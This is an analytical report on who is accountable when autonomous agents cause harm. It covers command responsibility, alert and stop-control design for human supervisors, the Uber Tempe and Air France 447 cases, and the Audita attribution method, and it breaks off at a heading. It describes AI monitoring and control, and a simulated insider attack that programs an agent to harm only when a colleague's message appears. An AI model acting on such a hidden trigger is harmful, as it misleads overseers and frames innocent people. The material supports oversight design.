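Buchan and Tsagourias think an autonomous cyber weapon, meaning software that picks and attacks targets in computer networks by itself, can sometimes count as a commander's subordinate. They argue that soldiers also make their own decisions but remain subordinates because they act within an organised system of command. A commander can likewise give such a weapon orders, limit it to certain networks, watch it, replace it or withdraw it. Whether this amounts to effective control depends on the design. A weapon with a short list of targets, live monitoring and a working off switch is under control, but one that enters a closed network and can't receive messages may not be. Their example is Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges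 and could not communicate with its operators once inside the plant.

Spadaro replies that armies make the same decisions about every weapon. They choose where to send a missile and when to withdraw it, but nobody considers the missile a subordinate. She argues that control over a tool differs from control over people, who can be trained because they have common sense and a basic morality, and who can be deterred by the threat of punishment. Commanders also have a duty to punish crimes or refer them to prosecutors, and they can do neither with a machine. In her view, they therefore lack effective control over it in the legal sense.

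This last step seems too quick. The usual definition is an ability to prevent *or* punish, and a commander with an off switch can prevent some things. Buchan and Tsagourias point out that the ICC's trial judges defined "repress" broadly enough to include restraining, which could cover repairing a weapon or taking it out of service.

Spadaro's argument about the underlying crime is harder to rebut. A superior is responsible for crimes that subordinates committed, and most war crimes require intent or knowledge. A machine can hit a civilian target, but on her account it can't have a guilty mind, so there is no complete crime for the superior to be responsible for. Buchan and Tsagourias reply that the harmful act is enough. They compare the weapon to a soldier who kills civilians while mentally impaired. The soldier may be excused, but the commander can still be guilty of failing to prevent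 the killing. Spadaro objects that such excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine never has a guilty mind. Accepting the comparison would make commanders criminally liable for accidents.

The absence of a crime can also protect superiors. If a weapon malfunctions and its human operator didn't intend the result, the operator has committed no war crime, so the operator's superior can't be held responsible for one.

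Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want judges to adapt the doctrine. They discuss software that recommends targets for people to approve, such as the Israeli army's Lavender and Gospel, and argue that commanders should treat it as a "digital subordinate". Commanders would have to train it, by testing and correcting it, and monitor it. Any discipline would fall on the humans responsible for it.

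Under their proposal, developers, procurement officers and operators would also count as commanders, because each influences which targets the software recommends. Buchan and Tsagourias exclude manufacturers and developers, and would treat a programmer as a joint commander only in very exceptional cases. Their older paper is more convincing on this point, because international courts have repeatedly held that influence, however strong, is not effective control. A developer who sold a purchasing agent two years ago may have made a serious mistake, but usually can't see what the agent is doing today or stop it.

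Speed would still be a problem even if every court accepted machines as subordinates. Malik and colleagues warn that a system acting at machine speed may produce no information that could alert a commander before the harm is done. Buchan and Tsagourias agree that if an attack comes within nanoseconds of a report, it is hard to say the commander knew in time. They add that a reasonable commander would not deploy an untested weapon, or one they can't control or reliably predict. The commander is then judged on the decision to deploy, much as the driver with epilepsy is held responsible for choosing to drive.

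Spadaro probably has the better case under present law, but she too expects a superior to make sure operators understand the system, to limit where and when it runs, to get reports on what it did, and to take a faulty system out of service. A company can adopt those duties without deciding whether software has a mind.

### Turning the three elements into design

A supervisor's control over an agent and knowledge of its actions depend largely on what other people built. The table shows what each element of command responsibility would require for an agent.

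| Element | Design feature | Evidence for an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A stop control that works in time | Records of test stops, with how long each took |
| Knowledge | An alert that reaches a named person on duty | What the alert contained, and when the person received and opened it |
| Measures | Options short of a full stop, and someone to report to | What the supervisor did after the alert, and why |

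A stop button gives Priya control only if the agent stops before the harm is complete. Suppose the agent makes a payment every twenty seconds, and she needs four minutes to read an alert, open the control page and press the button. The agent makes twelve more payments in that time. Even after she presses it, payments already in the bank's queue may go through, and a worker agent may keep running if its login token is valid for another hour.

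A delay can give a supervisor control when reacting quickly isn't enough. If the bank holds each payment for two hours, Priya can cancel all twelve. The company should also stop the agent on purpose every month or so, during harmless work, and record how long it takes, because a stop button that nobody has ever pressed is weak evidence that the supervisor could have stopped anything.

If the button also stops other agents, as disabling a shared account does, an investigator should count Priya's hesitation against whoever connected them.

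An alert creates notice if it reaches someone and contains enough information to worry them. Priya can understand what happened and why it matters from "Purchasing agent added a supplier and paid it within nine minutes, third time this week", whereas she would learn almost nothing from "Anomaly score 0.83". If she doesn't acknowledge the alert within fifteen minutes, the system should send it to Jon, her successor in the table, and record that it did.

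The Yugoslav tribunal's idea of notice is slightly wider than this. In the earlier Čelebići case, on which the Blaškić judges relied, the appeal judges held that information counts as notice if a superior had it, even if he had not read it. That rule is fair to a commander with three reports on his desk, but much less so to someone with three hundred unread messages.

An earlier incident changes what a supervisor has to do. As Spadaro argues, a weapon's first malfunction may be nobody's crime, but afterwards both the operator and the superior are on notice. If they keep using the weapon unchanged and it malfunctions again, they can no longer claim they were surprised. For a company, this means an incident should stay open until somebody decides to pause the agent, narrow its permissions or let it continue, and records a reason. Letting it continue can be sensible. Priya might give as her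 reason that the agent paid a $40 bill twice, the supplier returned the money, and a new check now blocks duplicates.

Whoever takes over as supervisor should inherit the list of open incidents. Courts have so far refused to hold a new commander responsible for crimes committed under the previous one. Buchan and Tsagourias disagree, arguing that a successor who learns of earlier crimes involving a weapon must reassess, reprogram or retire it. On either view, a new supervisor who has read the list and leaves the agent unchanged is responsible for that choice.

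Some supervisors can't stop the agent themselves. The Blaškić appeal judges accepted that a commander may, in some circumstances, fulfil the duty by reporting to the competent authorities. If Priya needs the purchasing director's consent to pause the agent, a prompt and clear message to the director may be all that can fairly be asked of her.

### One supervisor, 200 agents and 40 alerts a day

In a larger company, Rosa might supervise 200 agents that run day and night and together produce 40 alerts a day. Each agent would trigger an alert only about once every five days, so the system may look quiet to the people who own the individual agents.

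Forty alerts a day is a lot for Rosa. If they arrive evenly, about 27 come while she is off duty. A proper check takes twelve minutes, since she has to open the log, compare it with the task and perhaps phone the agent's owner. Checking all 40 would take eight hours. She has two hours a day for this work, so she can check ten properly or give each of the 40 three minutes.

Suppose one alert in a hundred points to something serious, which works out to about two serious alerts every five days. If Rosa picks ten alerts a day at random to check, she has a one in four chance of checking any given alert and a 56% chance of missing both serious ones.

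At 2:10 on Monday morning, a billing agent charges a customer's card $90 twice. Rosa opens the alert at 9:20, reads "duplicate transaction, $90", assumes the customer clicked twice and closes it after thirty seconds. At 3:00 on Thursday morning, the same fault makes the agent charge 600 customers twice, and some of them can't pay their rent.

Rosa couldn't have stopped the agent on Thursday night, because she was asleep and nobody was covering for her. But she could have paused it at any time between Monday morning and Wednesday evening, so she did have control over whether Thursday's harm happened.

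It is less clear whether she had notice. She opened the alert, but it reported only one double charge, which is an ordinary event. If the alert had shown that this was the agent's fourth duplicate since an update on Friday, it would have been alarming enough to justify further inquiry. The billing system had that information, but whoever designed the alert left it out.

She also had reasonable measures available short of shutting down billing for the whole company. She could have asked the agent's owner to check it, or limited it to a few charges an hour until someone had. Each would have taken a few minutes, but she had three minutes per alert and 39 other alerts to read.

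Rosa may deserve a little blame for guessing at the cause. The manager who gave her two hours to supervise 200 agents deserves more, particularly if she had warned that she could properly check only a quarter of the alerts, because the manager then knew the supervision was inadequate. Even without a warning, the manager could have calculated that she didn't have enough time.

The company can make Rosa's job possible. Suppose 24 of the 40 daily alerts are repeats with a known harmless cause, and another ten concern small reversible errors that the agents' owners can handle. That leaves six for Rosa, which take 72 minutes. At night, a program could pause any agent that double-charges five customers within an hour. On Thursday, that would have limited the damage to five customers, though it would needlessly pause some agents on other nights.

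Filtering carries its own risk, because someone has to decide that those 24 alerts are harmless. The company should record who made that decision, and a second person should check a sample every month.

The redesign makes Rosa a more useful supervisor, but also easier to blame. If she ignores one of six clear alerts when she had time to read it and a way to act on it, she has much less of an excuse.

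### Designs that keep a supervisor ignorant

A company can leave a supervisor less informed without anyone lying. It can set the alert threshold so high that nothing crosses it, send alerts to a shared mailbox that nobody has to read, or close alerts automatically after a day. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a week, a weekly summary that reports only a 99.7% success rate leaves 30 failures undescribed.

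Sending supervisors too much information has a similar effect. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that nobody can infer a commander's knowledge from reports that are unintelligible or too large and complex to manage. A company could therefore follow a rule to send supervisors every alert and still leave them knowing almost nothing.

Some of this happens by accident, or for good reasons such as sparing people pointless interruptions. But the rules about knowledge affect how much anyone gains from it. The table applies three of these rules, by analogy, to the alert about the $90 charge.

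| What happened to the alert | ICTY: "had reason to know" | Article 28, military: "should have known" | Article 28, civilian: "consciously disregarded" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa opened and closed it | Notice, if it was alarming enough | Notice, if it was alarming enough | Only if it clearly showed the danger and she chose to ignore it |
| It sat unread among 39 others | Possibly notice, because she had it | Depends on whether a reasonable supervisor would have read it | Probably no notice |
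| An engineer had switched it off without telling her | No notice | Fault if a reasonable supervisor would have asked | No notice |
| She had asked the engineer to switch it off | Probably no notice | Probably fault | Probably no notice, unless she already knew of the danger |

The tribunal's rule and the civilian rule both favour the supervisor who receives less information. But the trial judges in Čelebići warned that a superior may not stay wilfully blind to what subordinates do, so a supervisor who shuts off alerts because she suspects what they contain would be taking a serious risk. That motive is hard to prove, though, because supervisors can so often truthfully say they were getting too many alerts.

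A "should have known" standard removes most of the reward for not asking. But judges looking back at a disaster can easily persuade themselves that anyone would have asked the right question, which is a good reason for caution when the punishment is prison for war crimes. The standard is less risky when a company reviews its own supervision, since the result may only be a better alert or a second supervisor.

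Scharf and Bazzy also worry that ordinary fault rules encourage people to avoid learning how their systems work. They would prosecute as accessories those who knowingly contribute to a dangerous system, relying on the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who helped arm the group that attacked a village. But a rule that requires knowledge still favours those who know less. The incentive to avoid learning would disappear only if judges accepted another version Scharf and Bazzy suggest, which covers people who should have known.

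Before anything goes wrong, a reviewer can ask who could reduce the number of alerts and whether that person would benefit if the supervisor saw fewer. If an executive's bonus depends on how many tasks the agents complete, the executive shouldn't be able to change the alert threshold alone.

### The nearest civilian rules

Command responsibility is criminal law for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, so it doesn't cover charging 600 customers twice. The doctrine also assumes that superiors can discipline their subordinates, and prosecutors have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt. It can help in deciding what to ask about an office agent's supervisor, but nobody should use it to find that supervisor guilty.

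American law has two closer rules, both aimed at people more senior than Rosa.

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, executives can be guilty of certain offences they neither committed nor knew about. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1975 decision in *United States v. Park*. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970, the Food and Drug Administration told him about rodents in a Philadelphia warehouse. Its inspectors then found rodents at a Baltimore warehouse in late 1971, and again in March 1972 after the agency had written to him. Park said he had given the problem to capable subordinates and could have done nothing more constructive. A jury convicted him, and he was fined $250.

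The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. The government had to show that Park's position gave him the authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he had failed to do so. It didn't have to show that he knew of any wrongdoing. An executive can avoid conviction by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation. The earlier trouble in Philadelphia undermined Park's claim that he could safely rely on the same arrangements in Baltimore.

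So under *Park*, ignorance does little to protect an executive, but a real lack of control is a defence. An executive in charge of billing agents would have good reason to ask whether the stop control works. But the doctrine applies only to offences whose statutes allow it, mainly in areas such as food and drugs where a violation can endanger the public, so it would not normally cover a double charge. Many people also find it troubling to convict someone who knew nothing, and Park's small fine made that easier to accept than a prison sentence would have.

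The other rule concerns company directors and comes from a 1996 decision in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Caremark, a health care company, had paid about $250 million after investigations into payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. When he approved a settlement, Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that the company has a system for bringing important information to them.

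Delaware's supreme court later clarified that directors are liable if they set up no reporting system at all, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. Liability requires bad faith in either case, so a board that installs a mediocre system and reads its reports is usually not liable.

Directors can be held responsible for harm they didn't know about if they had no system for learning of it. In 2015, contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. Managers had received reports of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, but according to the shareholders' complaint the reports never reached the board, which had no regular process for discussing food safety. In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead despite the directors' ignorance, because the complaint gave good grounds to think they had made no effort to find out about the company's most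 important risk.

If a company's agents handle most of its billing, a similar effort would probably include requiring someone to report serious agent incidents to the board regularly. But *Caremark* claims belong to the company, so any money the directors pay goes to the company and not to the customers whose cards the agent charged twice.

In 2023, a Delaware judge held in a case about McDonald's that senior officers also have a duty of oversight within their own areas, which includes reporting warning signs upwards. This duty might cover a chief financial officer who learned of repeated double charges and told nobody. Rosa probably isn't senior enough for this rule or *Park* to apply to her, so her employer's judgement is likely to matter most to her.

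## Reconstructing the incident before assigning blame

Rosa's employer will probably learn of the 600 double charges from angry customers, and someone will want to know within hours who was at fault. The employer will first find that Rosa closed an alert about the same problem on Monday. It will need longer to find out what the alert left out and how little time she had to read it.

### Five steps, in order

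An inquiry is less likely to stop at the nearest person if it leaves fault until last. For the forged $48,000 bill, the pump company could take these steps:

1. Freeze the evidence. Someone who had no part in the payment pauses the agent, turns off the automatic deletion of logs, and copies the logs, the bill, the agent's instructions, the software versions and everyone's permissions.
2. Build a timeline, starting with the earliest decision that made the payment possible.
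3. List what each person could see and do at each moment.
4. Test which changes would have prevented the payment.
5. Discuss fault.

Investigators have to preserve a record of the system before anyone fixes it. For example, an engineer who removes the agent's permission to add suppliers may overwrite the setting that somebody needs to explain.

The third step might produce this table:

| When | Who | Could see | Could do |
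|---|---|---|---|
| Seven months before | Engineer | That the agent would both add and pay suppliers | Separate the two permissions, or ask for a second check |
| Ten days before | Supervisor | Three suppliers that the agent had added | Phone the suppliers, or pause the agent |
| The same day | Employee | A list of open invoices | Name the invoices to pay |
| The same day | Approver | A name, an amount and sixty waiting payments | Approve, refuse, or spend five minutes finding the bill |

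The table should leave out anything people learned later. The approver's click looks foolish now that everyone knows the supplier was fake, but the approver saw one ordinary name among sixty.

For the fourth step, an engineer can rerun the agent in a test copy of the system. If the agent stops every time it lacks permission to add suppliers, that permission made a difference. The company can't rerun the approver's decision, but it could give ten other clerks the same sixty payments on the same screen. If nine of them approve the forged bill, the screen and the workload probably matter more than this approver's character.

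The company reconstructs the incident before asking whether each person had a duty, real control and knowledge of the danger, and whether the record proves it. The whole process might take a week, which is reasonable when $48,000 is at stake but far too long for a $40 bill that the agent paid twice.

### Why air accident investigators don't assign blame

Aviation goes further by leaving questions of fault to a separate inquiry. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that set up the UN's civil aviation agency (ICAO), makes preventing accidents the sole objective of a safety investigation. Courts can still apportion blame or liability in separate proceedings, but the annex restricts their use of cockpit recordings and of what witnesses told the safety investigators.

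One reason is that a pilot who expects prosecutors to read her statement has an incentive to leave things out, and investigators may then miss a fault that will kill other people. Another is that people looking for a culprit tend to stop when they find someone who broke a rule, whereas a safety investigator still has to ask why the rule was so easy to break.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious road crashes as well as air accidents, follows the same principle. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB's report on a death in Tempe, Arizona, begins by stating that the agency "does not assign fault or blame". US law also bars anyone from using such a report as evidence in a civil claim for damages over the accident.

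Inside organisations, the usual compromise is called a just culture. Under the European Union's definition for aviation, an organisation doesn't punish people for acts that fit their training and experience, but it doesn't tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. So an air traffic controller who mishears a call sign should be able to report it without being punished, but that protection shouldn't cover a controller who turns up drunk.

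Many cases fall between these two. James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents, recommended a substitution test, which means asking whether other people with the same training would have done the same in that situation. The experiment with ten clerks is a version of this test. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, objects that who draws the line matters more than where it falls. If the manager who gave the approver sixty payments a day also decides whether the approver was reckless, the approver is likely to be found reckless.

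### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk, when an Uber test car hit and killed her. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed.

The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and its inward-facing camera:

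| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicts a vehicle travelling in the next lane | Looking down as the car leaves a curve |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, again stationary | Looking down |
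| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds off braking for one second | Looks up at about this time |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console, and she looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. Streaming records showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but it had recorded no such use. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later argued that she was reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

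Judging Vasquez from the dashcam video alone would have been too lenient. In the video, Herzberg appears only about two seconds before the impact, but NTSB investigators who went to the road at the same time of night found it much easier to see than the video suggested. A police officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

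The software performed badly too. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Its design didn't allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them. Uber had also programmed it to wait one second before emergency braking, because engineers worried about false alarms. It gave Vasquez no warning when that second began. When the second ended, it still didn't brake hard, because Uber had designed it not to when braking could only soften a crash.

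Uber had removed several safeguards. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, but Uber switched this off whenever its self-driving system was running, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's braking on. About five months before the crash, it went from two operators per car to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage. Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan.

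The evidence for what might have saved Herzberg varies in strength:

| Change | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Vasquez watches the road | The NTSB's timings leave her two to four seconds to react |
| Volvo's braking stays on | In Volvo's simulations, the car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the others, assuming ideal sensors |
| Uber uses its later software | Uber told the NTSB that this would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact, as Fortune (2019) reported |
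| A second operator is in the car | Plausible, but nobody tested it |
| Supervisors review the footage | Might have exposed the phone use earlier, but nobody tested it |

At least three changes would probably have prevented the death or made it less likely. Yet the NTSB named a single "probable cause", Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. There is no obvious reason for this ranking in the table. Although the agency doesn't assign blame, a reader could easily take "probable cause" to mean the person most at fault.

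### How the criminal case ended

Only Vasquez faced a criminal charge. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the charging decision to Sheila Polk, the attorney for another Arizona county. Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and returned the case. She didn't explain this finding in her letter, but she warned that the video probably didn't show events accurately and asked for an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen".

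Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. Her lawyer told the judge that with one person in the car, a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". The Superior Court of Arizona's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on supervised probation for three years and required her to pay restitution for the victims' economic losses.

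*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly when a self-driving car endangers others. The NTSB's timings suggest that Vasquez would have had time to respond if she had been watching. But it is hard to keep watching when things rarely go wrong, and she had completed that route 73 times with the car driving itself. The NTSB notes that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures.

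By the standards of a just culture, Vasquez's conduct was probably unacceptable if she was watching a show, because she would have been wilfully breaking a rule Uber had taught her. If she was reading work messages, Uber shares more of the fault. Because of her plea, no trial settled which she was doing, although the NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her.

Uber's managers also had notice. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, retrained nine and fired nine. There were probably more violations, because Uber checked footage infrequently, usually after someone reported a possible violation. In the middle of that period, it went from two operators per car to one. The case for blaming the company looks much stronger than the criminal outcome suggests.

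### Air France 447, in the safety report and in court

The crash of Air France Flight 447, which Elish used to illustrate her moral crumple zone, has now led to a safety report and two contradictory judgments. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, wrote its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) solely to improve aviation safety. The report's chain of events includes the iced sensors and "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path", in the translation quoted by AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012).

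The courts had to decide whether Airbus and Air France were guilty of involuntary manslaughter. Investigating judges dropped the case in 2019, an appeal court revived it in 2021, and a trial court acquitted both companies in April 2023. The trial court found some errors of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

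On 21 May 2026, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) convicted both companies and fined each the maximum of €225,000. That is less than €1,000 per company for each of the 228 people who died.

The court's *Les fautes retenues* (2026) lists the faults it found. Airbus:

- did not have the cockpit display explain the cause of the failure in its first seconds
- had no dedicated procedure for recovering from a stall before the accident, although experts thought that the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet
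- classified the sensor failure as "major" when "hazardous" would have allowed the regulator to ground the aircraft
- was slow to tell airlines about the danger

Air France:

- trained its crews inadequately for this situation
- did too little with its own crews' reports of iced sensors in 2008 and 2009

The court held that each of these contributed indirectly but certainly to the deaths. It rejected the defence's argument that the pilots' errors alone caused the crash.

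This is compatible with most of the BEA's account. The pilots' inputs could have destabilised the aircraft even if the companies were at fault for leaving the pilots unprepared. The BEA's account is harder to reconcile with the court's description of the companies as "solely and entirely responsible", quoted in DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). The court may have been referring to guilt rather than physical causes.

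Both courts found that the companies had made mistakes. They disagreed mainly about whether those mistakes had certainly contributed to the crash. Airbus points out in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the conviction also contradicts the public prosecutor's submissions, and says it will appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases. Air France said it would appeal too, so the conviction may not be final.

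Because the inquiries were separate, nobody had to wait for the courts before learning how to prevent another crash. The BEA finished its inquiry in three years, whereas the conviction took seventeen. Two of the BEA's three years went to finding the flight recorders on the ocean floor.

### The case for naming someone

A blameless inquiry may not satisfy the people who lost someone. Relatives of the Flight 447 victims fought for 17 years "to pinpoint blame", in the words of a Reuters report reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France* (2026). Hearing that the industry had already changed its training would have been little comfort to them. Many people think that victims are owed the name of whoever wronged them, and that an organisation that won't give one is protecting its own people.

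Blameless reviews can also shield managers. After failures, many software companies hold "blameless postmortems", in which staff describe what they did on the understanding that nobody will punish them. This is good for a programmer who typed the wrong command. But a manager who ignored three warnings gets the same protection, and may also choose who runs the review. The findings then tend to describe a "process gap" without holding anyone responsible for it.

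The NTSB's report shows a mild version of this problem. It gives the timing of Vasquez's glances to the tenth of a second, but it attributes the decision to remove the second operator to the company, not to any particular manager. A safety agency may not need that manager's name, but someone deciding who should be held responsible for Herzberg's death does.

An explanation is part of what victims are owed, and they can get one without anyone being found at fault. Before deciding whom to discipline, a deployer could give the people harmed by its agent a plain account of who decided what, including the decisions senior people made.

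The objection about managers is a good reason to hold a second inquiry, but not to merge it with the safety review. The safety review should come first and keep its interviews private. Different people should then run the second inquiry, using the frozen records and conducting their own interviews. The company should fix the second inquiry's starting date in advance, because otherwise it could keep postponing the inquiry by saying it is still learning lessons. The inquiry should also cover every decision in the timeline, so that it can't stop at the most junior person. This doesn't work well in a firm of five people, where the founder may have to ask an outsider to run the second inquiry.

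### Grading each party's contribution

In Tempe, several changes might each have saved Herzberg, and a list of them doesn't show how much each party contributed. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a way to calculate this for groups of agents, robots and human supervisors. It has three stages:

1. Each party signs every message, cites the earlier messages it is acting on, and states what effect the message should have. A sealed record makes later edits detectable.
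2. After an incident, a program checks whether each command's intended effect happened and contributed to the harm. It drops any command that fails this check.
3. The program gives the remaining commands, and any required action that nobody took, a degree of responsibility from 0 to 1.

To calculate the degree, the program looks for the smallest set of things that would have had to be different to prevent the harm. It may have to hold some other facts as they actually were. The formula is:

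```
degree = 1 / (things changed + things held fixed)
```

If a party contributed in several ways, it gets the highest degree that any one of those contributions produces. Before reporting a cause, the program reruns the incident without that cause to confirm that the risk of harm falls.

Suppose two of the pump company's agents each email the confidential price list to Halden Castings, and both emails arrive. Removing only one email would not prevent the leak, because Halden would still have the other. Anyone who checked each agent separately would therefore clear both. Preventing the leak requires removing both emails, so each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/2.

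If the first email arrives and the mail server blocks the second as a duplicate, the second agent gets 0 because its email never reached Halden. The first agent's owner might argue that the second email would have leaked the prices anyway, but that leak never happened, so it doesn't excuse the first.

Finally, suppose that only one agent emails the list, and a monitoring program that should have halted the agent fails to do so. Halting the agent would have been enough to prevent the leak, so the missing halt gets a degree of 1. The agent's email also gets a degree of 1, because the leak wouldn't have happened without it. The degrees therefore aren't shares of the blame and don't have to add up to 1.

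### Breach, cause and harm

A degree of 1 doesn't mean that anyone did wrong. Du and Chen therefore take four questions from negligence law and answer them for each party: what duty it had, whether it breached that duty, whether the breach made a difference, and how serious the harm was.

Combining breach and causation into a single verdict would lose important distinctions. In Tempe, Uber breached its own policy by not giving Vasquez a drug test after the crash, but that couldn't have caused the crash. Nadia's request for a valve price helped cause the leak to Halden, because the agent would have sent nothing without it, but she breached no duty. In the 2023 judgment on Flight 447, the court found errors but no proven causal link, so a verdict of "not responsible" would have hidden the errors.

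Assessing causation and culpability separately protects people from being framed. An insider can program an agent so that it does harm only when an innocent colleague's message is present, which makes the message a cause of the harm. Du and Chen simulated 600 such attacks. The innocent party's causal degree rose to 1 in every attack, but Audita never classified that party as culpable, because the party had breached no duty.

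### How well it worked

Du and Chen measured how far each method's answers were from the correct degrees, with 0 meaning a perfect match. They tested the methods on real failures of AI agents working together on school maths problems and on simulated robot accidents based on 42 public accident records.

| Method | Maths failures | Simulated accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Audita | 0.170 | 0.000 |
| An AI model that reads the log and names a culprit | 0.589 | 0.303 |
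| Removing one step at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley values, which average each party's contribution | 0.223 | 0.452 |

A version of Audita without access to the correct answers to the maths problems scored 0.159. In 138 of the 145 maths failures, the agent that made the mistake and the agent that combined everyone's answers were both responsible, so blaming only one agent would have been wrong.

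The perfect score on simulated accidents mainly shows that Audita calculates what it's supposed to, because Du and Chen worked out the correct degrees of responsibility using much the same definition that Audita applies. It doesn't show that a judge or a victim would agree. The main AI model they used as a judge, Qwen2.5-72B, is also much weaker than today's best.

Another result depends less on the definition. In 300 simulated accidents where nobody was responsible, Audita assigned no blame, while the AI judges named someone every time, even though the prompt allowed them to answer "NONE". A manager who asks a chatbot to find the culprit in a log may therefore get a name even when nobody was responsible, though a newer model might do better.

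Audita's advantage disappears when nobody can rerun the incident. On Who&When, Zhang and colleagues' collection of failure logs, a reduced version of Audita picked the right agent 41% of the time, compared with 41% to 51% for the AI judges.

### What the calculation assumes, and what it can't decide

The method's guarantees depend on three assumptions, and an ordinary company would struggle to meet any of them.

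First, the company must be able to replay the incident exactly, by rerunning the same model with the same settings and getting the same result. If a developer hosts the model, as with most purchasing agents, repeated runs give only statistical evidence. The method also counts human supervisors such as Wei as parties, but nobody can rerun their decisions.

The second assumption is that the parties influence each other only through recorded messages. When Du and Chen deliberately moved 31% of the coordination outside the record, Audita could no longer detect 15.7% of the responsibility, but it didn't shift that share onto innocent parties. At the pump company, though, the undetected part might be a phone call in which Ines asked Sofia to change the mail filter.

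The third is that nobody steals the keys the parties use to sign messages. Agents that share a key create the same problem as agents that share a service account.

Even if all three hold, someone has to write down the duties. Du and Chen found that changing the duties while keeping the causal facts fixed reversed the finding of culpability in about 70% of cases, so whoever writes the duties strongly influences who is found at fault. They also prove that, wherever careful agents can make honest mistakes, no rule about conduct can catch every harmful error without condemning some agents that did everything they should. A just culture faces the same difficulty when judging people.

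Du and Chen intend their results to inform human and legal judgment. Suppose the company's rules required Rosa to investigate every alert. The program would find that she had a duty, that she breached it on Monday, and that pausing the agent would have prevented Thursday's charges. Even if all of that were correct, someone would still have to decide whether it was fair to give her that duty when she had three minutes for each alert.

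## Applying the law to the people the record identifies

The 600 customers whose cards the billing agent charged twice can claim the money back from Rosa's employer, which received it, and a court can order the refund without deciding whether Rosa was at fault. In most claims over an agent's act, the company likewise pays or defends itself, and the question of who in the company was at fault may never come up.

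### Four routes to liability

Each of the main legal routes depends on a different part of the record.

| Route | What someone has to show | What the record needs to contain | Whom it usually reaches first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's or principal's liability | A wrong done in the course of the company's work | Whose task the agent was doing | The company that used the agent |
| Negligence | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and harm that followed | What people knew beforehand, and which precautions they considered | The company whose precautions failed |
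| Product liability | A defective design or warning that caused harm | Software versions, known faults, warnings, and events during the incident | The developer |
| Crimes of intent | A person who meant to do the forbidden thing, or knew they were doing it | Instructions and messages from before the act | An individual |

An employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. An AI agent isn't an employee, but courts have reached much the same result by treating software as the company's own instrument. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a US appeals court held an insurer to a lapsed policy that its computer had reinstated by mistake, reasoning that people are at fault when a computer doesn't think as a person would.

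A developer can sometimes be liable as the deployer's legal agent. In 2024, a federal judge in California let a rejected job applicant, Derek Mobley, sue Workday on the theory that its screening software made it a legal agent of the employers that used the software. The ruling was preliminary, and it concerned discrimination law, which explicitly covers employers' agents.

Product liability applies only to products, and courts in the United States have long disagreed about whether software is one. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed only where they concerned the app's design, not the ideas it expressed. That distinction should help people harmed by an agent's actions, since making a payment or deleting data isn't much like expressing an idea.

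### Moffatt v. Air Canada

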